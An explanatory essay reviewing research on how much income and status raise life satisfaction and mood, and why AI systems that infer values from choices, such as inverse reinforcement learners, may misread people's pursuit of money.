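# People's own mistakes about how much money and status improve their lives

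## What is the suspected mistake, and why does it matter to a machine that learns values?

People work long hours, commute and compete for promotion partly because they expect money and status to make their lives better. Psychologists and economists have gathered evidence that many of them expect too much, and philosophers suspected this long before that evidence existed. The mistake now matters to engineers who build systems that infer what people want from what they choose. Because many people choose money, such a system may overestimate how much it improves their lives.

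In *Is Money Overrated?* (2026), the economists Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião asked about 2,700 people in the United States to compare two job offers with the same title. One resembled the respondent's current or latest job, and the other paid 20% more for 20% more hours. For the average respondent, that meant moving from about $60,000 a year for a 36-hour week to about $72,500 for a 43-hour week. On a scale from 1 (definitely the shorter week) to 4 (definitely the longer one), respondents who had seen no research on the subject averaged 2.45, almost exactly the midpoint, so neither offer seemed clearly unreasonable. The economists also asked how much a 20% rise in income would change respondents' life satisfaction, meaning their overall rating of their life. On average, people expected a gain of 6.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while the research the economists drew on puts the effect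 at about one point.

Now suppose that one worker accepts the longer week, expecting a better life. Whether she has made a mistake depends on why she accepted.

### Four explanations of one choice

She may hold a false belief about what the money will do. Suppose the seven extra hours will lower her life satisfaction by three points. If she expects the raise to add 6.8 points, the offer looks like a gain of 3.8, but if the raise adds only one point, she ends up two points worse off. A false belief does not always lead to a bad choice. If the hours took away ten points, she would refuse on either figure, and if they took away half a point, she would be right to accept on either. The one-point figure is also an average, and money may do more for her. For that reason, Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião say they need an extra assumption before they can call people's high hopes for themselves a bias.

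Or she may have lost sight of what the money was for. She began taking overtime years ago to pay off a debt, and she still takes it whenever it's offered, though the debt is gone. In that case there may be no forecast to correct. If someone told her that the raise would add one point, she might well agree and sign anyway.

Her belief may also be accurate, and she may have aims other than her own happiness. One respondent in the survey was weighing extra hours to help pay for a wedding against time with family and the risk of burnout, and a person can want the wedding without expecting it to raise their score on any wellbeing scale. In the economists' model, life satisfaction is one thing people care about, and income can have other benefits. The economists also asked separately which job people would choose and which would make them more satisfied. Respondents favoured the better-paid job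 slightly more when asked which they would choose, as one would expect if some of them want money for reasons besides satisfaction. John Stuart Mill went further and held that money can itself become part of a person's happiness.

People can also lose by competing for rank. Suppose that she and a colleague want the same promotion, and that for each of them getting ahead adds four points, falling behind takes away four, and longer hours still take away three. If the colleague keeps normal hours, she gains one point by working longer. If the colleague works longer, she loses three points by doing the same and four by not doing so. Longer hours are the better choice for each of them whatever the other does, so both work longer, neither gets ahead, and each ends up three points worse off. Economists call what they are competing for a positional good because its value depends on having more of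 it than others, which means that not everyone can gain. Income may partly work this way. *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2006) cites evidence that a person's rank in the income distribution affects life satisfaction, and points out that the average rank stays the same however rich a society becomes.

Only the false belief and the forgotten purpose are the worker's own mistakes. The worker in the race sees her situation correctly, and if she alone took the advice to go home at five, she would fall from three points behind to four. Real people can have several of these motives at once, such as overrating the raise and also wanting it for the children. All four workers sign the contract, so their behavior looks the same to an outside observer.

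### Means and ends

The idea that people misjudge wealth because it is only a means is very old. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle sorts the things people pursue by whether they want them for their own sake. He calls wealth "merely useful as a means to something else" and classes it with flutes and other instruments. People want happiness only for its own sake. They want honour, the nearest thing to status that he discusses, both for its own sake and because they think it will make them happy. So a person who wants status for its own sake isn't making the mistake of someone who wants money for its own sake, although Aristotle thought honour too superficial to be the highest good because it depends on the people who give it. He also remarked that the same man takes happiness to be health when he is sick and wealth when he is poor. Psychologists would now suspect a focusing illusion, which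 is exaggerating the importance of whatever one is thinking about.

Money, status and influence are general-purpose means. They help with almost any goal, and so people whose goals differ all want them. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers a formula that makes the dependence exact:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here V(o) is the value that a person places on an outcome o. It equals r(o), what the outcome is worth to them in itself, plus the sum of the Impact terms, which are the differences they expect it to make to each other outcome xᵢ that matters to them, such as the wedding. If Aristotle is right about money, its r is zero and all its value comes from the Impact terms. A false belief inflates one of these terms. Someone who has forgotten why they wanted an outcome keeps the old V after the terms that once justified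 it have shrunk.

Adam Smith described both errors in a single chapter of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). The first is a failed forecast. A poor man's son, "whom heaven in its anger has visited with ambition", finds his father's cottage too small and imagines that he would be at ease in a palace. In the first month of trying to get one, he puts up with more fatigue than he could have suffered in a lifetime without it. In old age he concludes that wealth and greatness are "mere trinkets of frivolous utility". Smith believed he was the first to notice the second error, which is that people often care more about how well a means is made than about the end it serves. His example is a man particular about watches, who sells one that loses two minutes a day and pays fifty guineas for a better one, but is not always more punctual than other people. People admire palaces in the same way,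 as ingenious machines for producing ease, and give little thought to how much ease they produce.

Smith did not want everyone cured of this "deception", because he thought it "keeps in continual motion the industry of mankind", and he credited it with farming, cities and the sciences. He agreed with the old man that the palace gives little satisfaction, but he also observed that the old man reaches this verdict in sickness or low spirits, and that people in good health find the palace beautiful again. *Adam Smith and the Wealth-Worshipping Spectator* points out that the story is about a passion for great, status-changing wealth, which differs from a prudent wish for material comfort, so one should be careful about applying it to a 20% raise. A worker who needs the longer week to cover the rent, for example, does not share the passion of the poor man's son.

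### Judging a life and living it

To say that people expect too much from money, we need a measure of what they get from it. The two main candidates are life satisfaction and emotional well-being. Researchers measure life satisfaction with a question such as "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" Emotional well-being is how a person feels from moment to moment, averaged over time. To measure it, researchers prompt people for their feelings during the day or ask them to recall yesterday episode by episode, with each feeling weighted by how long the episode lasted.

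The two measures can give different results for money. Kahneman and colleagues surveyed 745 women in Columbus, Ohio, in May 2005. Household income had a correlation of 0.32 with life satisfaction but only 0.06 with happiness over the previous day, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Random error in the second measure probably doesn't explain the gap, since a separate group of 229 women who answered twice, two weeks apart, gave about equally stable answers on both. The researchers suspect that a question about life as a whole makes people think about where they stand relative to others, which they don't usually think about as they go through the day. A survey of women in one city can't establish the size of the difference, but it shows how the longer week could raise the worker's rating of her life without making her days more pleasant.

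In economics, the word "utility" has a similar double meaning. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. It gives the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him but different experienced utility. Anyone who relied on revealed preference, a preference inferred from what a person chooses, would conclude that he does not mind the shocks.

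Predicted utility, a person's belief about how an outcome will feel, comes between the two. People base that belief partly on memory, which can mislead even those without amnesia. In a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came just before, and the patients who had it rated the whole procedure more favourably. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* that people also make systematic errors in predicting how they will feel after a change in circumstances, because they underestimate how far they will get used to it.

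The worker with a false belief bases her decision utility on a wrong prediction, while the worker who has forgotten the purpose no longer bases hers on a prediction. Someone who was never aiming at pleasant experience can't be accused of either mistake. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin accept this and limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgment has already made experience the relevant standard.

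### How a machine infers what people want

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want or value from their choices, words or ratings, and acts on the result. One way to build it is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and finds by trial and error the behaviour that scores highest. In chess, the rule can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for most of what people care about. To get around this, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with behaviour assumed to be optimal and looks for the reward function behind it. A typical program guesses a reward function, works out how someone pursuing it would act, compares that with what people did, and adjusts the guess until the two match as closely as possible.

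The method works at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

A common form of the method assumes that the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals the difference in their total expected value to the chooser. If half of all workers take the job offer with the longer week, the odds are even, the logarithm is zero, and the program infers that the benefit of 20% more pay exactly offsets the burden of 20% more hours. If three in four take it, the program infers that the benefit exceeds the burden by log 3, or about 1.1 units.

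A program can misjudge what people value if it assumes that their beliefs are accurate. According to Rawat and Rust, a strong assumption that helps to identify the reward is that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real probabilities. The worker described earlier loses three points to the hours and expects 6.8 from the raise, which brings only one. If the program assumes she knows this, it has to find another reason why she signed. Perhaps she loses less than a point to the hours, or perhaps she values money for its own sake. Either way, the program would steer her towards more long weeks. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warn of the same problem with a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict every cigarette and still fail to identify what that person values.

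A program can also mistake a means for an end. De Font-Reaulx imagines a woman, Miriam, who gets a flu shot. An inverse reinforcement learner might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding to her, when she only wants to avoid the flu. This mistake is fairly harmless with vaccines but could matter a good deal with money, because people pursue money every working day, and a system that treated income as a reward in itself would keep seeking it for a worker after it had stopped benefiting her.

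De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do for a person who smokes only because of a false belief that smoking is nearly harmless. The worker's case raises the same question. A value learner could record her pursuit of money as a preference and help her earn more. It could treat the pursuit as an error and act instead on the evidence about what will improve her life. Or it could defer to her informed preference, meaning what she would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over.

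## How much does more money improve people's lives, and does the gain last?

A worker who expects a 20% raise to add 6.8 points to her life satisfaction is mistaken only if the raise adds less than that. Researchers have argued for years about how much money improves people's lives, and their best-known dispute is over whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. If it did, anyone above that income who worked longer hours in the hope of more pleasant days would be making a mistake, and a value learner could correct all of them with a single rule.

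### The plateau at $75,000

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton argued in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010) that emotional well-being plateaus as income rises. They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a telephone survey of about 1,000 US residents a day by the polling company Gallup. To measure emotional well-being, Gallup asked yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether people had felt enjoyment or worry during a lot of it. Respondents also rated their life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The ladder measures much the same thing as a question about life satisfaction.

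Ladder ratings rose with income all the way up. People in households earning $90,000 to $120,000 a year put themselves 0.23 steps above those earning $60,000 to $90,000, and people earning more than $120,000 put themselves another 0.23 steps higher. For mood, the share of "yes" answers on happiness, enjoyment and smiling rose by 0.8 percentage points between the lower two of these groups, but by only 0.35 points between the upper two. Kahneman and Deaton could not distinguish the smaller rise from chance, even with more than 110,000 people in the comparison. Worry and sadness also stopped falling, and stress levelled off at about $60,000. They concluded that emotional well-being does not improve beyond about $75,000 a year. That much-quoted figure is the midpoint of an income band, so the plateau could begin anywhere up to $90,000.

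Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no plateau in how good people felt as income rose. He used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments, usually three times a day for several weeks. They gave about 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Killingsworth compared their average answers with log income, a scale on which equal percentage changes in income count as equal steps. The slope was 0.109 for household incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 for incomes above that.

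The two sides then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed the smartphone data by comparing people at the same point in the happiness distribution of each income band, rather than comparing averages. At the 15th percentile, where a person is less happy than 85% of people with a similar income, the slope was 1.90 points per unit of log income up to $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Doubling a household's income from $40,000 to $80,000 therefore goes with a gain of about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale, and doubling it from $150,000 to $300,000 with about 0.2. At the 30th percentile the slope hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th it became steeper above $100,000, which none of them had expected.

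The plateau exists only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that a higher income does not relieve the miseries that remain at $100,000, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression.

The yes-or-no questions had made the plateau seem to apply to everyone. Suppose a person says she was happy yesterday whenever she would have scored the day above 40 out of 100. If more money lifts her typical day from 35 to 45, her answer changes from no to yes. If it lifts her from 60 to 70, she says yes both times and the survey doesn't record the gain. Such questions mostly detect unhappy people becoming less unhappy. Among Gallup's high earners, positive answers were already at 89% of the maximum, whereas only 5.5% of the smartphone answers were at the top of the scale. Killingsworth and colleagues think Kahneman and Deaton might have reached the right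 conclusion if they had described their results in terms of unhappiness.

Money has a small influence on mood, even without a plateau. In the smartphone data, the correlation between log income and average happiness was 0.09, so income accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. Median happiness was about five points out of 100 higher at $250,000 than at $15,000. At that rate, a 20% raise would correspond to a gain of roughly a third of a point. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income had about the same effect on mood as a weekend, and less than a third of the effect of a headache.

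Some researchers still find thresholds elsewhere. *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* (2018), by Jebb, Tay and colleagues, used Gallup's worldwide poll of 1.7 million people and found that emotional well-being stops rising at $60,000 to $75,000 and ratings of life as a whole at $95,000. The first limit has the same weakness as the American plateau, because it also rests on yes-or-no questions. The second doesn't, because people rated their lives on a ladder with eleven steps. *Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, which draws on five surveys, reports thresholds for life satisfaction of €30,000 in France, €40,000 in Germany and €80,000 in the United States, though the American threshold is only partial. By contrast, *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* finds that the effect of log income on people's ratings of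 their lives shrinks as income grows but never reaches zero. The evidence is fairly clear that life satisfaction in the United States keeps rising well past $100,000, but the evidence for other countries is mixed.

### Percentages and dollars

Kahneman and Deaton explain the relation between well-being and log income by comparison with the senses. People notice a change in the brightness of a light or the loudness of a sound in proportion to what was there before. Similarly, a $100 raise means little to a financial executive and a good deal to someone on the minimum wage, while doubling both their incomes might affect them about equally.

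The figure of one point for a 20% raise, which Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião took from earlier research, can be extended to a raise of any size:

points gained = ln(new income ÷ old income) ÷ ln(1.2)

Doubling an income adds 0.693 ÷ 0.182, or about 3.8 points, which is equivalent to about 3.8 successive raises of 20%. Multiplying it by ten adds about 12.6 points. The formula uses only the ratio of the two incomes, so a doubling adds the same number of points for a cleaner and a surgeon, though it takes many more dollars to double the surgeon's income.

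| Current income | Extra income needed for one point | Points from an extra $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $4,000 | 2.2 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | 0.85 |
| $200,000 | $40,000 | 0.27 |
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 0.11 |

By this calculation, a worker earning $60,000 would have to earn about $207,000 to gain the 6.8 points that people expect from a 20% raise.

The last column also shows why people's ratings of their lives can seem to level off as income rises, even when they are still going up. If the same percentage raise always adds the same amount to ratings, each extra dollar adds less as income grows, so a graph with income in dollars climbs steeply and then seems to go flat. Kahneman and Deaton point out that many researchers mistook that bend for proof that money stops mattering to these ratings.

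In Killingsworth's *The Price of Happiness* (2024), the average happiness of Americans in each income band, from $10,000 a year to over $500,000, rose almost exactly in a straight line with the logarithm of income, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.09 across individuals in the same body of work, because averaging over everyone in a band cancels out the other things that affect happiness, such as temperament, health and marriage. Income therefore predicts well which of two groups is happier on average, but very poorly which of two people is happier.

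People also differ in how much income seems to improve their lives. Killingsworth asked participants how important money was to them. The slope of happiness on log income was 0.149 among those one standard deviation above the average in the importance they gave money, and 0.035 among those one standard deviation below. He can't say why. The second group may never have cared about money, or they may have tried to buy a better life with it and failed. Either way, a worker who values money highly has some grounds for expecting more from a raise than the average person gets.

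Killingsworth also released a report in 2024 on people far richer than those in his smartphone sample. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, he compared more than 33,000 working Americans with two wealthy groups from earlier studies, one of millionaires around the world and one from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that the wealthy groups' average life satisfaction was 5.5 to 6 on a seven-point scale, against 4.6 for people earning about $100,000.

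Money alone probably does not explain that gap. On a 0 to 100 scale, even the smaller difference, from 4.6 to 5.5, is about 15 points. If each 20% increase in income adds one point, a 15-point gain would require income to rise fifteenfold, from $100,000 to $1.5 million a year. Yet CBS News describes the millionaires as holding between $3 million and $7.9 million in assets, which would not normally produce nearly that much income. People who become rich, or who agree to answer surveys about it, may have been unusually satisfied to begin with. The samples are also uneven, and a 1985 study of very rich Americans described by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues had only 49 participants.

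Evidence from outside the rich world is growing. *Global Mental Wealth* (Ruggeri, Valenzuela-Catarí and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as *Global well-being in 2025*, reports a survey of 53,799 people in 92 countries, conducted between June and August 2025. They rated ten statements, such as "I feel full of energy", from 1 to 7. The statements cover support from friends and a sense of meaning as well as mood, so they measure something broader than either life satisfaction or emotional well-being. Lagidze (2026), one of the paper's 261 authors, described the results in an October 2026 article, *In a 92-country survey of nearly 54,000 people, well-being kept rising*, which reported "no clear point where more money stopped helping". The paper's abstract is more cautious than that headline. It reports that well-being tended to rise with income, but also that many groups had "languishing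 mental health", particularly young adults and people in higher-income countries.

### What happens when people get money by chance

All of these studies compare richer people with poorer ones. Kahneman and Deaton warned that their data describe only differences between people and do not show how a person would react to a raise. Cheerful, healthy people may find it easier to earn well, so happiness may be partly a cause of higher income. Killingsworth found that most of the association between income and happiness remained after he adjusted for age, sex, marriage and education, but he could not adjust for everything. To measure the effect of money, researchers need to study people who got it for reasons unrelated to how happy they were.

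For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing, and asked about happiness, mental health, overall life satisfaction, and satisfaction with particular parts of life, such as health, leisure and personal finances. Large-prize winners were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, and the gain showed no sign of fading. Most of this gain seems to have come from greater satisfaction with their finances. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller.

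The lottery study is the best evidence that money can cause a lasting rise in life satisfaction. It also finds the same difference between how people rate their lives and how they feel day to day that appears in the surveys. But a prize has to be large to matter. A win of $200,000 spent evenly over 20 years adds $10,000 a year, a 20% rise for a household on $50,000. That would raise well-being by about one point if the relationship between income and well-being in the surveys is causal.

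Smaller windfalls can also help. In a 2007 study summarised by Donnelly and colleagues, Gardner and Oswald followed 137 British lottery winners, most of whom had won modest sums. Two years after the win, their mental well-being had improved compared with that of people who won little or nothing.

Cash transfers are closer to a raise, because the sums are smaller and often arrive monthly. McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2022) pooled 45 studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries, with about 117,000 participants. After two years on average, recipients reported better well-being and mental health than people who had received no cash, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Larger transfers had larger effects. *Wealth Redistribution Promotes Happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022) describes an experiment in which 200 people in seven countries received $10,000 each. Recipients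 in the three poorer countries gained about three times as much happiness as those in the four richer ones. If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, a difference in that direction is expected, since $10,000 is a far larger percentage of a Kenyan income than of a Canadian one.

Recent trials in the United States have been less encouraging. In one of the largest, 1,000 adults on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that the larger payments reduced stress and improved mental health in the first year. The improvement in mental health had disappeared by the second year, although the payments continued. Jaroszewicz and colleagues (2022), in *How Effective Is (More) Money?*, randomly gave Americans in poverty $2,000, $500 or nothing, and found no improvement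 in recipients' reported well-being over the following 15 weeks.

These American results conflict with the Swedish one less than they seem to. The health analysis of the monthly payments mainly measured stress and distress, which didn't improve much for the Swedish winners either. The recipients also knew the payments were temporary. Still, for someone on $30,000 a year, $1,000 a month is a 40% raise, and many people would have expected it to make them feel better for more than a year.

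### Getting used to it

When people get used to a gain or loss and their well-being drifts back towards where it was, psychologists call it hedonic adaptation. The study most often cited for it is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman. It compared 22 winners of major lottery prizes with 22 non-winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the non-winners, and they took less pleasure in a series of everyday events. Brickman and colleagues proposed that this was because the thrill of winning makes ordinary pleasures seem dull by contrast, and the new pleasures that money buys lose their novelty.

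The study is too small to support the conclusions that later writers drew from it. With 22 people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. If ratings of life satisfaction have a standard deviation of around 20 points out of 100, that is 17 points, more than the 12.6 that a tenfold rise in income would bring. Brickman and colleagues would probably have found no difference even if the money had improved the winners' lives as much as the surveys suggest. They also took no measurements before the win, so they couldn't observe anyone adapting. And as Replication Index (2026) notes, the theory that people get used to everything doesn't easily explain those who stay happy for decades, such as couples content together for 50 years.

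A much better test came from Germany, where the same people answered a survey every year. Di Tella, de New and MacCulloch (2010), in *Happiness adaptation to income and to status in an individual panel*, used the answers of 7,812 people in western Germany from 1984 to 2000. Each rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The economists then estimated an equation that, in simplified form, looks like this:

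satisfaction this year = α₀ log(income this year) + α₁ log(income last year) + … + α₄ log(income four years ago) + other factors

If a person's income rises and stays up, the effect in the first year is α₀. In the second year, the previous year's income is also higher, so the effect is α₀ + α₁, and by the fifth year it is the sum of all five coefficients. If people adapt, α₀ is positive and the later coefficients add up to a negative number. For example, if α₀ is 1 and each of the others is −0.2, the gain is 1 in the first year, 0.8 in the second and 0.2 by the fifth. The other factors include marriage, employment, education and a recent hospital stay. They also include a constant for each person, so the equation compares people with themselves in other years, and a cheerful temperament isn't counted as an effect of money.

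The Germans adapted to income, which had no statistically significant effect on life satisfaction after the fourth year. They did not clearly adapt to status, which the economists measured with an international score for the prestige of each occupation. In the first year, a rise of one standard deviation in prestige went with the same gain in satisfaction as a rise of 0.52 standard deviations in income. Over five years, the equivalent rise in income was 2.85 standard deviations. If the effect of prestige is about as large in both comparisons, income's long-run effect is a little under a fifth of its first-year effect. For the 20% raise, that would leave about 0.2 of the original point.

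In *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel* (Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch, 2007, working-paper version), people on the political left adapted to income but not to status, while people on the right did the reverse. The paper interprets this as a sign of real differences in what the two groups value. It also found hints that losses lower satisfaction more than gains raise it. A person who had 63,195 marks a year after a drop of 2,721 was about as satisfied as one who had 60,971 marks without any drop. So a worker who gets used to a raise and later loses it could be worse off for a while than if she had never had it.

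### Why did the winners stay satisfied?

The Swedish winners were still more satisfied after a decade, while the German gains had mostly disappeared after about four years. The researchers in both countries asked about satisfaction with life as a whole, so the distinction between life satisfaction and mood doesn't explain the different results.

Part of the answer may be where the money came from. A lottery prize doesn't come with a change of job. A German household's income usually rose because of something else, such as a promotion, a change of employer or a partner going back to work. If a new job pays more but wears someone down over several years, their satisfaction falls while their income stays up, and the fall appears in the equation as adaptation to income. A promotion can also lead people to compare themselves with better-paid colleagues. Earlier research cited by Di Tella and colleagues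 found that the income people aspire to rises roughly in step with the income they have. A lottery winner who keeps the same job and neighbours may have less reason to aspire to a higher income.

Security is another possible explanation. In Killingsworth's smartphone data, people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of the association between income and happiness, and trouble paying bills accounted for 38%, with some overlap between the two. A family that spends its whole raise on a bigger mortgage is no more secure than before, but someone who saves a prize stays better protected against a bad year. This fits the Swedish finding that satisfaction with personal finances accounted for much of the lasting gain, although for the Germans it is only a conjecture.

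How people adapt to more money also depends on how rich they already are. In *Happiness Adaptation to Income Beyond Basic Needs*, Di Tella and MacCulloch returned to the German panel and added surveys of more than 600,000 Europeans. They found that wealthier Germans and the richer half of European nations adapted to further gains, though in the nations this could take more than five years. Statistical noise can also hide a lasting gain. Going by the survey slope, a 5% raise is worth about 0.03 points on the German scale of 0 to 10, and people report their incomes imprecisely, so the effect could be permanent without reaching statistical significance.

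The lottery study is stronger evidence about cause, and it shows that people don't always adapt to having more money. But the German panel is closer to the choice most people face, which is whether to earn more by changing how they work. For a worker deciding whether to work the longer week, it suggests that the point she gains may well shrink over the next few years. She would be unwise to count on the longer hours becoming easier as quickly.

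### Growth without happiness

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones at any one time, yet average happiness in the United States had stayed flat since the Second World War while incomes rose considerably. The two usual explanations of this Easterlin paradox are that people adapt to higher incomes and that they care about their income relative to others'. The German results are consistent with both explanations, with people adapting to income but continuing to benefit from rank.

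Critics doubt that the paradox is real. *Economic development and emotional well-being* followed 33 European countries and found that life satisfaction and emotional well-being both rose and fell with economic output, including within the same country over time. Di Tella and MacCulloch's findings fall between the two views. In the richer half of the world's nations, they found that growth from 1960 to 2005 added no happiness beyond what the living standards of the 1960s had already brought. In the poorer half, they could not rule out that growth was still adding as much happiness as before.

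The logarithmic relationship between income and well-being helps explain the dispute. If income per person grows at 2% a year, it takes 35 years to double, and a doubling is worth 3.8 points out of 100. On a ladder from 0 to 10, that is a rise of about 0.01 a year, which a modest increase in loneliness or ill health could cancel. If richer people's gains come partly from their rank, growth would add even less.

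## Does higher status improve people's lives?

A worker who gets a raise usually moves ahead of some other people in income, so part of the apparent benefit of money may come from rank. Researchers call income rank a form of status, but they also use the word for respect from people one knows and for formal position, such as a manager's job. Evidence about one kind of status doesn't automatically apply to the others, because a plumber can earn more than a head teacher and a manager can have the title without being respected.

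### Earning more than other people

Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness*, tested whether people's satisfaction depends on how much they earn or on how many people they out-earn. They used seven rounds of a British household survey, with 86,679 answers from about 12,000 adults who rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. For each person they calculated a rank:

R = (i − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

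Here n is the number of people in the comparison group and i is the person's place in it, counting up from the lowest earner. In a group of 11, the lowest earner has a rank of 0, the sixth has 0.5 and the highest has 1.

The highest earner in the country was about 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied than the lowest. Log income also predicted satisfaction when the researchers tested it alone. When they put income rank and log income in one equation, the effect of rank barely changed, at 0.30, and the effect of income disappeared. The results were similar when they ranked people only against others in their region, of their age, or of their sex and level of education.

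However, rank predicted life satisfaction only slightly better than income did. The equation with rank explained 8.38% of the variation in life satisfaction and the one with log income 8.26%, both including the contribution of age, marriage, disability and other characteristics. The effect of rank was also much smaller when Boyce and colleagues compared people with themselves in other years. In that comparison, going from the bottom of the national ranking to the top adds 0.06 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is around 20 points out of 100, that is 1.2 points, against 6 points in the comparison between people. The smaller figure is better evidence of what happens to someone who moves up, because differences in temperament between people can't explain it. But it may be too low, because people report their incomes imprecisely and the errors obscure small changes from year to year.

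People also seem to compare themselves more with those above them than with those below. The rank measure predicted satisfaction best when Boyce and colleagues counted each higher earner 1.75 times as heavily as each lower earner. The sixth-highest earner in a group of 11 has five people above her and five below. Giving the higher earners this extra weight lowers her rank from 0.5 to 5 ÷ (5 + 1.75 × 5), or 0.36.

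Income rank could help explain why an extra dollar matters less to the rich. Incomes are crowded at the lower end, so an extra $10,000 raises a low earner's rank much more than a high earner's.

If rank matters, people can become less satisfied without losing any money. Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched interviews with 8,944 Americans living in couples, conducted between 1987 and 1994, to average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours said they were less happy. The survey interviewed the same people more than once, so Luttmer could check whether the pattern arose because unhappy people had moved to richer areas, and concluded that it did not. The most likely explanation was that people care about how their consumption compares with that of others. But richer neighbours can also benefit people, perhaps through better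 schools or safer streets, and research on neighbourhoods has found both good and bad effects.

People's sense of their own social rank may matter more to their well-being than their income does. *The Association Between Objective and Subjective Socioeconomic Status and Subjective Well-Being* (Tan, Kraus and colleagues, 2020) combined 357 studies with 2.35 million participants. Many of the studies asked people to place themselves on a ladder with the richest, best-educated and most respected workers at the top. (Gallup's ladder is different, because people use it to rate their own lives.) Overall, well-being correlated about equally with position on this social ladder (0.22) and with income (0.23). But in samples with both measures, well-being correlated more strongly with ladder position (0.22) than with income (0.15).

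Some of that advantage is probably an artefact. A cheerful person may rate both her standing and her life generously, but she has less room to be generous about her salary. When Tan and colleagues adjusted for optimism, self-esteem and similar traits in the 12 studies that allowed it, the correlation between perceived standing and well-being fell from 0.31 to 0.25. Standing also seemed to matter less in unequal countries, although they had expected it to matter more there because there is more to compare. So there is good evidence that people care about rank, but weaker evidence on how much they would gain from a higher one.

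### Respect from people one knows

Few people know where they rank in national income, but most have some idea what their colleagues think of them. In *The Local Ladder Effect*, Anderson, Kraus and colleagues (2011) argued that respect and admiration in face-to-face groups improve well-being more than income and education do. They ran four studies and combined life satisfaction with positive and negative feelings into a single measure of well-being.

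In the first study, 80 students in 12 groups, such as sororities, rated how much they respected and admired one another. The researchers combined these ratings with the students' ratings of themselves and the number of leadership posts they had held. This combined measure of status had a standardised effect of 0.35 on well-being, while family income relative to the rest of the group had an effect of 0.02. The comparison favoured status, since the income mostly belonged to the students' parents.

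The second study, of 315 adults across the United States, suggests why respect might help. After adjusting for extraversion, sex and ethnicity, the researchers found a coefficient of 0.30 for respect and 0.09 for income and education. When they also adjusted for how accepted people felt in their groups, the coefficient for respect fell to 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Much of what people get from respect may therefore be a sense of belonging, which, unlike top status, everyone in a group can have.

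These correlations don't show what causes what, so Anderson and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 228 people to compare themselves with someone at the very top or bottom of a ladder. One version of the ladder ranked people by their respect and influence in the groups that mattered to them. Participants who compared themselves with people at the bottom, who had none, reported higher well-being than those who compared themselves with people at the top. Another version ranked people by wealth, education and jobs, and on that one the comparison made no difference. The experiment shows that reminding people of their standing can change their answers a few minutes later, but not that earning respect improves their lives.

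The fourth study comes closer to that. It followed 116 business students from a month before graduation to nine months after, when most had moved from a group of classmates to a group of colleagues. Students who gained respect in the move also tended to gain well-being (a standardised effect of 0.22). Household income roughly doubled on average, but average life satisfaction rose only from 5.07 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale. However, the students themselves rated how respected they were, so a good year could have raised their ratings of both respect and well-being.

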